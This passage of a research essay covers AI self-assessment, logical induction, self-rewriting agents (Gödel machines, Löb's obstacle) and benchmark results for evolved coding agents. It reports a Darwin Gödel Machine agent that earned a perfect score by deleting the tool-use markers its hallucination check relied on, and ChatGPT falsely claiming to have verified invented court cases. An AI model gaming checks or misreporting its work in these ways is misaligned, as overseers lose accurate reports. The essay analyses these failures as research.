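The agent would give up its conclusion if it consulted the first record, and would keep it with modest confidence if it consulted either of the others. Roush advises using the most specific group for which the agent has data and whose features it has reason to think relevant. This advice favours the 56% record. If the agent used that record, it would no longer be akratic, because its belief would match its view of how well the belief is supported.

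But more specific groups contain fewer cases. With 101 cases, the typical sampling error on a rate of 56% is about 5 percentage points. With ten cases it is about 16 points, and the agent could no longer tell whether its conclusion was more likely true than false. If the agent kept dividing its record by programming language, type of flaw and time of day, it would soon have no past cases to compare with each new conclusion.

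Roush argues that the rule need not lead to endless corrections, because each correction needs new evidence. Suppose an agent has moved from 90% to 70% and now asks how reliable it is when it is 70% confident. To correct itself again, it needs a record of past cases in which it started at 90% and then moved to 70%. There are fewer of these than there were cases for the first correction, and the agent may have no data on them. It should stop when its evidence about itself runs out, which Roush suspects often happens after one step. She thinks chronic self-doubters believe they are repeating one question, when they are actually asking a new one each time and have no evidence to answer it.

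### Vouching for oneself

Roush's rule helps only if the agent's beliefs about its own reliability are sound, and an agent could easily form flattering ones. Suppose it rechecks 100 old conclusions by reasoning through each one in the same way as before, and reaches the same answer every time. It counts 100 successes out of 100 and raises its confidence. This record is no evidence that the agent is reliable, because it would have repeated any mistake it made the first time. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. The pilot could do the same by assuming that every belief she kept at high altitude was true, then citing those successes as proof that thin air doesn't affect her.

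Christensen's remedy is a principle he calls Independence, which requires people to assess a challenge to a belief without relying on the reasoning behind that belief. A record of resolved events meets this requirement. So does the record Agolli would give to the self-assessment, as long as someone has checked the conclusions the agent kept against the facts.

No check can be completely independent of the agent's own reasoning, though, because evaluating reasoning requires reasoning. An agent that compares its forecasts with the news must still read the news correctly and assume that its past reliability is a guide to the future. If it gives the question to another program, it must rely on its own judgment that the program is trustworthy.

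An agent can use its present methods to examine those same methods without being circular in the bad sense, provided it exempts none of them and changes the ones that fail. A useful test of its reasoning is one that the reasoning could fail. For example, an agent that suspects its arithmetic can check that 17 × 24 = 408 by dividing 408 by 24. It uses arithmetic both times, but a slip in the multiplication would probably produce a mismatch. Repeating the multiplication in the same way is a weaker check, and consulting a note that reads "my arithmetic is reliable" is no check at all, because the note would read the same if the arithmetic were terrible.

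Passing such tests still isn't proof. A reasoner could expect every pattern to reverse, so that the more often something had happened, the less it would expect it to happen again. If told that this method had always failed, it would conclude that the method was due to succeed. Its beliefs would support one another, and nothing in them would lead it to change. Most reasoners are protected from this by where their methods came from. Evolution would have removed animals that learned this way. Training on correct answers should do something similar for an AI system, but a system trained mainly to agree with itself has no such protection.

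### Whether reflection is worth the trouble

The philosopher Hilary Kornblith doubts that examining one's own beliefs does much good, even in ordinary cases. He argues from psychological evidence that people who reflect on a belief usually endorse it, often for reasons they make up afterwards. They become more confident because they feel they have screened the belief for errors, but he considers the process "almost useless for improving our reliability". If he is right, a typical self-assessment is close to Agolli's echo.

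Nagel (2024), in *Reflection, confabulation, and reasoning*, finds a tension in this position. Kornblith also holds that reflection uses the same ordinary mental processes as other thinking, so it is hard to see why they should be so misleading whenever people apply them to their own beliefs. Nagel looks for the conditions in which reflection goes wrong, and uses chatbots as a test case.

Nagel's example of failure is the lawyer Steven Schwartz, who in 2023 asked ChatGPT for court decisions that supported his client and received several that didn't exist. When he asked whether one of them was real, ChatGPT replied that it had double-checked and found the case in legal databases, which it couldn't access. Nagel explains that a model's earlier statements become part of the text it has to continue. Because ChatGPT had already described the case as real, it was more likely to produce a source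 for it than a retraction.

Her example of success comes from the same generation of models. Google's PaLM solved 17.9% of a set of school maths problems when its prompt included one sample problem with only the final answer, and 58.1% when the sample answer was worked out in steps. The model could already do the arithmetic, and writing out the steps helped it apply that ability. These results are from 2022 and current models do far better, but they still offer a useful contrast with Schwartz's question, which produced a verdict on a claim. The worked example led the model to use other things it had learned. *Kornblith and His Critics* (2025), the volume for which Nagel wrote her chapter, includes a long reply by Kornblith.

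In *On The Epistemic Value of Reflection*, Ambardekar accepts Kornblith's psychological evidence and his standard of reliability for the sake of argument, but objects that the evidence covers only people reflecting alone. Nagel similarly argues that the capacity to reflect naturally supports dividing complex problems among several thinkers. Explaining one's reasons can help a colleague find the faulty one, even if it rarely helps the person explaining them.

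The evaluator in Agolli's case is a colleague of this kind, but it only warns that such investigations are usually defective, which leaves the agent to choose between deferring and standing firm. If the evaluator had identified a doubtful step, the agent could have examined it. The agent could also test the conclusion itself by running a harmless command through the function in an isolated copy of the library. If the command ran when it should have been blocked, the agent would have evidence independent of its own reasoning that the function was exploitable.

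## Logical induction, a mathematical model of beliefs that improve with thought

Agolli's security agent could run a test to find out whether the function is exploitable, or it could think harder. The answer depends on source code the agent has already read, so it may only need more time to work out what the code implies. Ordinary probability theory can't describe this situation, because it assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed a mathematical model of a reasoner that doesn't know all these consequences but whose beliefs become more accurate as it thinks.

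### Why probability theory leaves nothing to work out

Take the claim that the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is a 7. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit might reasonably give this 10%. But if the claim is true, it follows from the rules of arithmetic, and by the laws of probability a claim is at least as probable as anything that implies it:

if A ⇒ B, then P(A) ≤ P(B).

A reasoner who obeyed these laws would have to be as sure of a true claim about the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, and give a false one 0%. Calculating the digit could therefore never change the reasoner's credence. Garrabrant and colleagues call uncertainty about such claims logical, as opposed to empirical uncertainty about something like a hidden coin toss, which no amount of thinking would resolve.

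A mathematician may have good reasons to suspect a connection that nobody has proved. Applying the law only after someone has proved that A implies B gives no guidance on what to believe before then.

The usual argument for the laws of probability is that if a person's credences break them, a bookmaker can offer her a set of bets, known as a Dutch book, on which she is certain to lose. However, a bookmaker who has calculated a digit of π can also win for certain against someone who hasn't. To be safe from every bookmaker, she would have to know all of logic. Garrabrant and colleagues require only that a reasoner be safe from bookmakers with limited computing power, in the sense that none of them can keep winning forever.

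### A market in unproved claims

The model works like a stock market:

1. A theorem prover publishes a growing list of proved statements, adding to it day by day.
2. Each claim φ has a share that is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's credence in φ on day n is the price, P_n(φ), at which it will buy or sell the share.
3. A trader is a program that reads the prices up to and including today's and places orders. Its running time on day n may grow only as fast as some fixed power of n, such as n³. Its orders must also vary continuously with the prices, so that a tiny change in price never turns a large purchase into a large sale.
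4. Each day, one works out what the trader's cash and shares would be worth in every case that the published theorems leave open. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, have a lower limit but no upper limit.

A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no such trader can exploit, meaning that none can gain without limit while risking only a bounded loss.

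A trader can make money without knowing which of the claims it bets on are true. Suppose the theorem prover has proved that at least one of φ and ψ is true, and shares in them cost 20 and 30 cents. A trader that buys ten of each spends $5 on shares worth at least $10. Garrabrant and colleagues think of each trader as adding a small piece of logical knowledge to the prices.

"Logical Induction" proves that logical inductors exist by constructing one. The algorithm goes through a list of all possible traders, limits how much each can lose, and combines them into one large trader, giving less weight to those further down the list. On day n, it searches for prices at which the large trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whichever claims are true. Since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on never exceeds 1, the large trader can never be more than $1 ahead. If any trader on the list could gain without limit,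 the large trader would too, so none of them can.

Suitable prices always exist because traders' orders change continuously with prices. If orders could switch abruptly from buying to selling, some claims would have no stable price. One example is a claim that is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents, which traders could then buy at any price below 50 cents and sell at any other.

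### Why prices of 0.7 cannot last

Suppose a program can easily list a series of claims, such as that certain distant digits of π are even, and half of the claims are true. The reasoner is overconfident and assigns each one a probability of 0.7.

A trader sells a share in one claim for 70 cents and waits for the theorem prover to settle it. The trader keeps the 70 cents if the claim is false and pays out $1 if it is true, then moves on to the next claim available. Its average gain per sale is

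0.5 × 0.70 − 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.20.

After 1,000 sales, half of them of true claims, the trader is $200 ahead, and its gains keep growing without limit. A logical inductor therefore can't keep these prices. When the algorithm searches for prices, it accounts for the trader's orders in advance and lowers the price until the trader can gain almost nothing by selling.

The argument requires that the claims be easy to list, though they may be hard to settle, and that each eventually be proved or disproved. The trader holds only one unsettled share at a time, which limits its risk. It may still lose money at first, since ten true claims in a row would cost it $3, but such losses are bounded if the proportion of true claims approaches one half.

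The proportion must also be one half among the claims that the trader sells, and it skips any that come up while it is waiting. If those it sold all happened to be true, it would lose 30 cents each time. Garrabrant and colleagues' proof for this kind of trader therefore assumes that the claims are pseudorandom, meaning that no efficient rule, even one that uses the prices, can pick out an endless group with a different proportion of truths. If that proportion is p, then

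P_n(φ_n) → p as n grows,

where φ_n is the nth claim in the series. The price in the example therefore approaches 0.5.

If every claim in an easily listed series has a proof, their prices approach 1, even if finding the proofs takes far longer than listing the claims. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how G. H. Hardy could come to trust Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough earlier ones.

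### Calibration

To state the result on calibration, let t_i be 1 if the ith claim is provable and 0 if its negation is. Let w_i be a weight between 0 and 1 that selects which claims to check. For example, it could select claims with prices between 0.65 and 0.75, tapering off at the edges. The average error over the selected claims is

B_n = Σ w_i (P_i(φ_i) − t_i) / Σ w_i,

where both sums run from 1 to n. Suppose that the claims are easy to list, that each has a proof or a disproof, and that an efficient rule sets the weights, varying continuously with the prices. The weights must also add up to infinity, so that the check never runs out of claims. Then B_n returns arbitrarily close to 0 again and again, and if it settles at any value, that value is 0.

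Selecting by price gives ordinary calibration, so about 70% of the claims priced near 0.7 are true, provided that the frequency settles. Because one can also select by topic, a reasoner can't satisfy the theorem by being overconfident about one easily identified topic and equally underconfident about another. The theorem also rules out a constant price of 0.7 in the earlier example, whether or not the claims are pseudorandom, because B_n would settle at 0.2.

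The frequency of true claims doesn't always settle. Suppose the claims come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and the claims in each block are all true or all false, depending on a digit of π that no efficient program can predict. A credence of 50% is right for each claim. But if the block of 1,000 is true, at least 90% of the claims so far are true, and if the block of 10,000 is then false, at most 10% are. Anyone who judged the credences by the frequency after either block would wrongly conclude that they were badly off.

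Feedback solves this problem if it arrives soon enough. If an efficient program can work out how the earlier selected claims turned out before the reasoner has to assign a probability to the next one, B_n is certain to approach 0.

### Knowledge of its present beliefs

Arithmetic can describe computer programs, including the one that sets the prices. A logical inductor can therefore have credences about its own credences. For any easily listed series of claims and any limits a_n and b_n that an efficient rule sets from the prices, there are margins δ_n and ε_n that shrink to zero such that

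if a_n + δ_n < P_n(φ_n) < b_n − δ_n, then P_n("a_n < P_n(φ_n) < b_n") > 1 − ε_n.

If the credence lies outside the limits by at least δ_n, the reasoner assigns a probability below ε_n to the statement that it lies within them. For example, a reasoner that keeps giving 74% to claims of some kind will become almost certain that its credence in them is between 70% and 80%.

Language models have no such guarantee. Even for a logical inductor, the theorem covers only the value of the credence, and doesn't guarantee that the reasoner knows how it arrived at 74%.

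The theorem also holds for paradoxical claims. Suppose a friend with a brain scanner asks how likely you think it is that "at ten o'clock tomorrow, you will give this claim a probability below 80%." If you become confident that the claim is true, you have reason to think it is false, and vice versa. For a series of such claims, a logical inductor's credence approaches 80%, so closely that no efficient trader can profit by guessing whether it will be above or below 80%.

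### Trust in its future beliefs

Let f(n) be a day later than n, given by a rule that a program can compute in reasonable time. For any easily listed series of claims,

P_n(φ_n) ≈ E_n[P_f(n)(φ_n)],

where E_n is the reasoner's expectation on day n and the difference shrinks to zero as n grows. This is the martingale property again, now for a reasoner that learns by thinking.

Garrabrant and colleagues also prove a result they call self-trust. Roughly,

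P_n(φ_n | P_f(n)(φ_n) > p) ≳ p,

where ≳ means "at least, apart from an error that shrinks to zero". Suppose the reasoner now doubts a claim. If asked how likely the claim would be if its later credence were above 95%, it would still answer at least about 95%.

The exact version replaces the condition with a quantity I, which rises gradually from 0 to 1 as the later credence passes p_n:

E_n[1(φ_n) · I] ≳ p_n · E_n[I].

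Here 1(φ_n) is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The gradual rise allows for claims about the later credence itself. Suppose a claim is that the reasoner will later give this same claim a credence below 50%. Learning that the later credence will be 50% or more shows that the claim is false, so the reasoner is right not to defer to that credence. Systems based on proof can't have strong forms of self-trust. One obstacle is Löb's theorem, which is also a problem for agents that rewrite their own code.

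Trusting the later prices differs from rechecking a conclusion by repeating the same reasoning, because the later prices have to withstand traders that profit from mistakes. The theorem prover also supplies outside evidence in the form of checked proofs.

### Corrections without explanations

In this model, a bad habit of reasoning is a pattern in the prices, which the reasoner corrects when a trader can profit from it. Traders that lose their budget drop out, and traders with winnings can make larger bets, so influence shifts towards those that have detected real patterns. The program and the list of possible traders never change, so this is a case of reflective capacity without self-modification.

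The algorithm keeps its past prices and the proved theorems, but doesn't record why it changed a price. By contrast, Meta-AQUA could identify the faulty definition that had misled it, and ForecastCompass stores its lessons in ordinary language. Someone who wanted to know why a logical inductor had lowered a price from 0.7 to 0.5 would find only a large collection of programs whose orders roughly balance at the new price. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter version of the paper, describes the updating mechanism as "not very transparent".

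This has some benefit, because a trader's influence depends on its bets, not on whether its strategy sounds sensible. CogRSI's written rules, by contrast, could raise accuracy while being false, so they misrepresented what the model had learned. But people who oversee a reasoner made of traders can't read a proposed correction and object to it before it takes effect.

### Limits of the model

All these guarantees concern the long run, so they don't show that the reasoner's beliefs are good on any particular day. If every price were set to zero on day 23, the series would still count as a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that no program can calculate, for every provable claim and every level of confidence below 100%, a day after which the price stays above that level. Such a program could be used to decide whether any given claim has a proof, which is known to be impossible.

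The algorithm requires an enormous amount of computation. It tries one set of prices after another and checks each against every combination of truth values for the claims that the traders are betting on. With 30 claims, there are more than a billion combinations. Garrabrant and colleagues don't intend the algorithm for practical use. They compare it to Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which describes an ideal method that no computer can run. The basic idea of that method, combining many predictors and giving more weight to the accurate ones, is common in machine learning.

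The model also gives no guidance on what to think about. One can't direct a logical inductor to concentrate on Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and nothing in the model corresponds to Liu and van der Schaar's metacognitive planning. A real system can't examine all its habits, so it has to decide which to examine first.

Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but a logical inductor's axioms can't prove this in general. The inductor learns to expect one of these outputs for each new input, but never becomes certain that the pattern holds for all inputs. No computable method can become certain of every true generalisation of this kind and also have logically consistent beliefs in the limit. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) presents further results on the limits of computable inductive logics.

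Researchers still use logical induction as a theoretical model. *Math for AI safety* (2026) introduces it when discussing FairBot, a program that cooperates with another program if it can prove that the other will cooperate. FairBot either finds a proof within its time limit or doesn't. Logical induction is one way to assign probabilities to statements that a program has neither proved nor disproved.

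### Changing one's mind without new evidence

On the usual Bayesian account, a rational person changes her credences only when she learns something new. If she learns E, her new credence in a hypothesis H should be

P_new(H) = P_old(H | E).

Suppose a mathematician spends an evening thinking about a conjecture and raises her credence from 60% to 75%. She has made no new observation to condition on, as standard Bayesian updating requires. In *Radical Probabilism*, Demski describes a form of Bayesianism, invented by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, that allows beliefs to change in ways other than conditioning. On this view, the mathematician may be rational. A logical inductor also changes its credences without using Bayesian conditioning.

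A defender of the usual account could reply that the mathematician did observe something, because she noticed that she had thought of a promising argument. But if her credences obeyed the laws of probability exactly, a provable conjecture would already have a credence of 100%, and no observation could raise it. The defender could instead treat her change of mind as a response to a noisy signal. Her odds rose from 1.5 to 1 to 3 to 1, as they would after evidence that is twice as likely to appear if the conjecture is true as if it is false. This description can be useful, but a similar one fits any change between two credences short of certainty, so it doesn't show that her change was justified.

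Another reply is that if a person changes her credences without following the usual rule, a bookmaker with much more computing power might work out how she will change them and bet accordingly. This danger is real, because logical induction protects a reasoner only from efficient traders. But it only weakly supports the usual rule, because the same bookmaker could also beat anyone who tried to follow that rule without knowing all of logic.

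Another question is what makes one change of mind better than another. *Radical Probabilism Revisited*, an essay in memory of Jeffrey that Cambridge University Press published online in 2022, argues that his view can meet two challenges. The first is that it seems inconsistent to treat probabilities as subjective while holding that some judgments are better than others. The second is that decision theory, as Jeffrey understood it, gives no guidance on what people ought to do.

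Logical induction suggests a partial answer to the first challenge. A way of forming credences is worse if an efficient trader can keep winning bets against it. This standard applies to a habit over an endless series of claims, so it can't settle whether the mathematician was right to move to 75% on a single conjecture.

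## Agents that rewrite their own code

A logical inductor keeps improving its beliefs without changing its program. In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a program that could rewrite any part of itself, provided it first proved that the rewrite was worthwhile. He called it a Gödel machine, after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how statements of arithmetic can refer to themselves. The machine remains theoretical, but several recent coding agents are named after it and use tests instead of proofs.

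### Proof before every rewrite

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, gives the machine two programs to start with. One deals with the outside world, for example by steering a robot, and it may do this badly at first. The other is a proof searcher, which looks for ways to improve the whole. It has a set of axioms describing the hardware, the cost of each computation, the environment as far as the designers know it, and the machine's own code. The axioms also define a utility function, such as the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

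u(s, Env) = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) | s, Env].

Here s is the state of the machine, Env is the state of the environment, r(t) is the reward at time t, and T is the end of the machine's life.

The proof searcher tries out possible rewrites, each paired with a proof in progress. It can add an axiom to the proof or apply a rule of inference to earlier lines, but no instruction lets it add a line that doesn't follow. When it proves that making the rewrite now would yield higher utility than leaving the code as it is, the machine makes the rewrite, which may also replace the proof searcher.

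If the machine leaves its code unchanged, it can still find a better rewrite later. Suppose the expected total reward is 110 if the machine makes a rewrite available today, but 125 if it keeps searching. It can't then prove that today's rewrite is better, so it keeps searching. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite the machine makes is the best available, relative to its axioms, resources and utility function. In *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007), he adds that this holds even for rewrites that destroy the proof searcher. A machine with little time left might do best to delete the searcher and spend the time on its task.

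The Gödel machine has to ignore any improvement it can't prove, and Gödel showed that some true statements have no proof. Schmidhuber isn't troubled by this, because he thinks people could do little with such improvements either. He seems to underestimate people, who often adopt a method because it worked when they tried it, without proof that it will keep working. The machine's proofs also depend on its axioms about the environment, and if those are false, it could prove that a harmful rewrite is useful.

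### More reward or better beliefs

A Gödel machine chooses rewrites by their utility, which may have little to do with whether they improve its beliefs. Suppose the machine scores 1 point for each history question it answers correctly. It checks every date against a second source, answers 10 questions an hour, gets 90% right and states 90% confidence. After a rewrite that drops the check, it would answer 12 questions an hour, get 80% right and state 99% confidence. Its score would rise from 9 points an hour to 9.6, so it would make the rewrite, even though its beliefs would become less accurate, less well supported and badly overconfident.

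The machine would decide differently if its utility function were the RLCR reward. Under that reward, an answer scores p² − (q − p)² on average, where p is the chance that it is right and q is the stated confidence. The old procedure would score 10 × 0.81 = 8.1 points an hour and the new one 12 × (0.64 − 0.036) = 7.2, so the machine would keep the check. Schmidhuber allows any utility function that a designer can write down formally, including this one. But a machine that could choose its questions might choose easy ones to raise its score.

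### What an agent can't prove about its successor

An agent that rewrites itself many times has to trust the versions that come after it. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve successors much like themselves, which then approve similar successors, repeating like tiles on a floor.

Researchers looked at proof because small risks add up over many rewrites. If each rewrite has an independent 0.1% chance of ruining the agent, the chance of ruin over 1,000 rewrites is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A rewrite that passes a set of tests usually still carries some risk of this kind. A proof is only as reliable as its axioms, but if those are true, the risk does not grow with the number of proofs.

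Some readers who discussed the paper on the forum LessWrong doubted that this requires proof. One pointed out that the risk may shrink with each rewrite. If the risks are 1%, 0.1%, 0.01% and so on, the total stays below 2% however many rewrites there are. Another suggested using martingale theory. If X measures the agent's soundness from 0 (permanently ruined) to 1, and no rewrite lowers X's expected value, then the chance that the agent escapes ruin is always at least the current value of X, because X never exceeds 1. A third replied that this only restates the goal, since somebody still has to find rewrites that meet the condition.

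Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares took up the problem in the report *Vingean Reflection*, which the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced in *New report* (2015). The name refers to the novelist Vernor Vinge, who noticed that an author can't work out exactly what a character cleverer than the author would do. Similarly, an agent can't predict exactly what a more capable successor would do. If it could list the successor's actions in advance and check each one, it would hardly need the successor. The agent therefore has to base its approval on how the successor reasons.

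Suppose the agent reasons in a formal theory T and acts only when T proves that the action is safe. It wants to build a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same theory. Write □φ for "T proves φ". The argument for approving the successor would go as follows:

1. If the successor takes an action b, then □(b is safe). The agent can prove this by reading the successor's code.
2. If □(b is safe), then b is safe.
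3. So any action the successor takes is safe.

The agent gets stuck at step 2 because of a theorem the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If a theory T that includes basic arithmetic proves □φ → φ, then T also proves φ. The agent can therefore prove step 2 for an action only if it can prove the action safe directly, which is the work it was meant to leave to its successor. If T could prove □φ → φ for every claim, it would prove every claim, including 0 = 1.

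The theorem has a short proof. Suppose T proves □φ → φ, and add "not φ" to T as an axiom. The enlarged theory proves "not □φ", the statement that T doesn't prove φ. But T fails to prove φ exactly when adding "not φ" leads to no contradiction, so the enlarged theory has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a theory of this kind can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. Adding "not φ" to T therefore leads to a contradiction, which means T proves φ.

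The successor may reason well, and the agent uses the same theory to make its own decisions, but the agent has no general proof that the theory leads only to truths. *A simple model of the loebstacle* shows how this can affect behaviour. Each agent in a sequence can continue, quit or explode, and ideally they would all continue. An agent chooses an option when it can prove that the option is worth at least a certain amount. Under some lists of amounts, an agent fails to continue because it can't rule out that the next agent will find a proof in favour of exploding. Such a proof would exist only if arithmetic were inconsistent, but arithmetic can't prove its own consistency.

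### Ways around the obstacle

An agent can still prove that a weaker theory is sound. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true, and so on. An agent that uses T₁₀₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉₉, which can approve one that uses T₉₈. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* describes the general rule that an agent can trust only a strictly weaker reasoner. Such rewrites are a poor way to improve, because each version can prove less than the one before, and after 100 rewrites the agent can't approve another.

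In parametric polymorphism, the agent and its successor use the same theory, which refers to a number κ without fixing its value. Roughly, when the successor proves a claim about κ, the agent may accept the same claim about κ − 1. Because κ has no fixed value, the theory doesn't weaken from one version of the agent to the next. Another method, Herreshoff's "waterfall", uses an endless series of slightly different theories, and an agent using one of them can trust a successor that uses the next.

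Too much trust causes a different problem, the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent has to press a button once, on any day it likes. Each day it proves that tomorrow's version will make sure the button gets pressed, so it leaves the job to that version. Every version reasons the same way, so the button never gets pressed and every version's conclusion is false. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* reports that parametric polymorphism and a modified waterfall both avoid this paradox and Löb's obstacle, but that researchers remain dissatisfied with these solutions and haven't said clearly what else they want.

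Agents could also stop requiring proof. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that Löb's obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong didn't show that such agents would approve successors like themselves, but Demski and colleagues sketch results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility. Logical induction also gives a reasoner a form of trust in its own later beliefs.

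### Could an agent prove that new standards are better?

In the LessWrong discussion, Nick Beckstead questioned whether Löb's theorem matters for most improvements. An agent could use its existing standards of evidence to judge a faster computer, a better search algorithm or a better statistical technique. He thought the theorem would matter only if the agent wanted to show that one set of fundamental standards was better than another. But he guessed that an agent with minimally decent standards could never prove that changing them would be an improvement, unless the agent was inconsistent.

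There is a good argument that he was right about standards of proof. Suppose an agent that uses a theory T considers switching to T′, which is T plus the axiom "T is consistent". If T is sound, T′ is also sound and proves more truths, so switching would be an improvement. But to prove that T′ is consistent, the agent would have to prove that T is consistent, which it can't do in T. The agent can prove the soundness of weaker theories, which might be faster to use, but not of T′.

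Paul Christiano replied that the problem was more serious than Beckstead suggested, because it also affects agents that never change their standards. His example was an agent that is offered $10 to destroy itself. To refuse, it has to believe that it will do something worth more than $10 if it survives, which requires trusting its own future decisions. Wei Dai had made a similar point, but he took it as a reason not to base decisions purely on proofs. Christiano agreed that real agents probably won't, but he thought that using probabilities weakens the impossibility results without showing how an agent could soundly trust itself.

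Beckstead's distinction is still useful, because most of the changes described in earlier sections don't alter the agent's basic standards. A forecasting agent that stops counting correlated signals twice can justify the change by its existing standards and its record of resolved predictions. An agent can also have good evidence for a change it can't prove. If it tries T′ on thousands of claims, later finds ordinary proofs of many of T′'s conclusions, and finds no contradictions, it has some reason to trust the rest, much as Hardy came to trust Ramanujan. But this evidence persuades only an agent that already accepts track records as a guide.

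### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests changes to an agent's code instead of requiring proof that they help. It starts with one coding agent and keeps an archive of every working version. At each step, it picks a version from the archive, uses a language model to suggest an improvement based on the tasks that version failed, and has the version edit its own code. The new version then attempts a set of programming tasks. Weaker versions stay in the archive because later edits to them may produce better ones. The underlying language model's weights never change.

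After 80 rounds, the agent solved 50.0% of tasks on SWE-bench, which uses real bug reports, up from 20.0%, and 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, up from 14.2%. The edits gave the agent better tools for viewing and changing files and had it compare several candidate solutions. Some of these edits probably improved its judgment of which solutions were right, but the benchmarks measured only how many tasks it solved.

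The researchers also tried to use the system to correct a failure of belief. The agent's language model sometimes wrote text that looked like the output of a tool it had never run, such as a log of passing tests, and then treated that text as real. The check for this relied on markers in the agent's records that indicated tool use. One version of the agent got a perfect score by removing the code that recorded the markers, despite instructions to leave the markers alone. This prevented the check from detecting invented output but did not fix the underlying problem.

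In that case, the agent could edit the record that others used to judge it. An agent could do the same to any of the reasoning records described in earlier sections. A forecaster that could delete its failed predictions would look well calibrated. The researchers could trace the cheating because the system kept a history of its code changes, and the agent had no control over that history.

### Revising the reviser and the judge

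The Darwin Gödel Machine has a fixed method for proposing changes. HyperAgents, a later system, combines the part that performs tasks and the part that proposes changes in one program, and can edit both. Its tasks have included reviewing papers, grading proofs and designing rewards for a simulated robot. In Liu and van der Schaar's terms, part of its self-improvement loop is intrinsic, because the system can adapt its own learning process. But people still choose the tests that determine which versions are kept.

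*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) lets the tests change too. Its system evolves agents that write code, papers or proofs alongside evaluators that judge the results. It divides the search into periods, each with one fixed evaluator that grades all the work. Meanwhile, possible replacements compete on a separate set of cases with known answers, such as human decisions to accept or reject papers. At the end of the period, the best-scoring evaluator takes over, and the system erases every score that depended on the old one, because scores from different evaluators aren't comparable.

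The evaluators are the part of this system most like a reasoner that improves its beliefs. A reviewer judges whether a paper deserves acceptance, and the system revises the reviewer's code using a set of human decisions as outside evidence about such judgments. An agent that revises its standards of evidence could apply the same rule about old scores to its old beliefs. If it learns that it used to trust unreliable sources, it should reconsider the beliefs it got from them.

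To limit the effect of luck, the search ranks candidates by a cautious estimate of their success rate. After S successes and F failures, it uses a low percentile of Beta(1 + S, 1 + F), such as the 5th. An agent with 8 successes in 10 attempts gets an estimate of about 0.53, while one with 80 in 100 gets about 0.73. These are the search's estimates of how often its agents succeed, not the agents' confidence in their own answers.

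The researchers used the programming benchmark DeepSWE to compare their best coding agent with the best agent from a similar search whose evaluator stayed fixed. All the agents ran on the language model GPT-6 Astra. The columns show how much reasoning the model did while solving the tasks. During both searches, the coding agents used the low reasoning setting, and the part of the system that proposed edits used the high one.

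| Agent's code | Low (% solved) | Medium (% solved) | High (% solved) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 68.8 | 76.8 | 83.0 |
| From the search with a fixed evaluator | 75.0 | 78.6 | 82.1 |
| From the Red Queen Gödel Machine | 82.1 | 85.7 | 85.7 |

The lead over the standard code shrinks from 13.3 points at the low setting to 2.7 at the high one, so much of the gain may come from having the agent do what the model already does when it reasons for longer. On Polyglot, the new search led the fixed-evaluator search by only 1.8 points, though it used fewer tokens.

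Paper writing has no answer key, so the evolved reviewers supplied the only score during the search. Separate AI judges then accepted 40.5% of the resulting papers, compared with 21.8% for the baseline. This shows that the writers learned something that carried over to other judges. But those judges were also AI systems and may share the reviewers' preferences, so the result isn't evidence that human reviewers would like the papers more.

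Iacob and colleagues found that their reviewers were too lenient towards papers written by AI, and they reduced this bias. When the system chose a replacement for a reviewer, it gave candidates credit for agreeing with human decisions and for rejecting AI-written papers that the old reviewer had accepted. This produced a reviewer that was equally strict with AI and human work. The method is crude because it can reward candidates for rejecting papers that deserved acceptance.

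The researchers call such reviewers "calibrated", by which they mean equally strict with both kinds of author. A reviewer can meet that standard and still be right about only 60% of the decisions it makes with 90% confidence. The main results for the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Red Queen Gödel Machine are pass rates, acceptance rates and grades. None of these would change if an agent became much more overconfident while producing the same work.

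### When a useful rewrite makes learning harder

A rewrite can improve an agent's current results but make the agent worse at learning from new evidence. *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) shows when this can happen. The paper considers changes to five parts of an agent: its learning algorithm, the set of hypotheses it can represent, its architecture, the kind of computer it runs on, and the process that chooses which changes to make. Like a Gödel machine, the agent makes a change when it can prove that the change raises utility, but this agent considers only the immediate gain.

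The danger is that the agent will have too many hypotheses to choose from. Suppose an agent sorts numbers into two groups by picking a cutoff and putting everything above it in one group. If the cutoff works on 1,000 examples, it will probably work on new ones. If the agent then rewrites itself so that it can assign any number to either group, it can fit the same 1,000 examples perfectly even if they were grouped at random, so a perfect fit is no evidence that it will sort the next number correctly.

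A standard measure of this flexibility is the VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension. It is the size of the largest set of examples for which each possible labelling has a hypothesis that fits it. The cutoff rule has a VC dimension of 1 because it can put a single number in either group, but can't put the lower of two numbers in the upper group and the higher one in the lower group. Wang and colleagues prove that an agent keeps its guarantee of being able to learn from any source of data if and only if there is a finite limit on the VC dimension it can reach by rewriting itself. If each rewrite can add flexibility and the utility function rewards both a better fit and greater flexibility, the agent may keep rewriting itself until it loses the guarantee.

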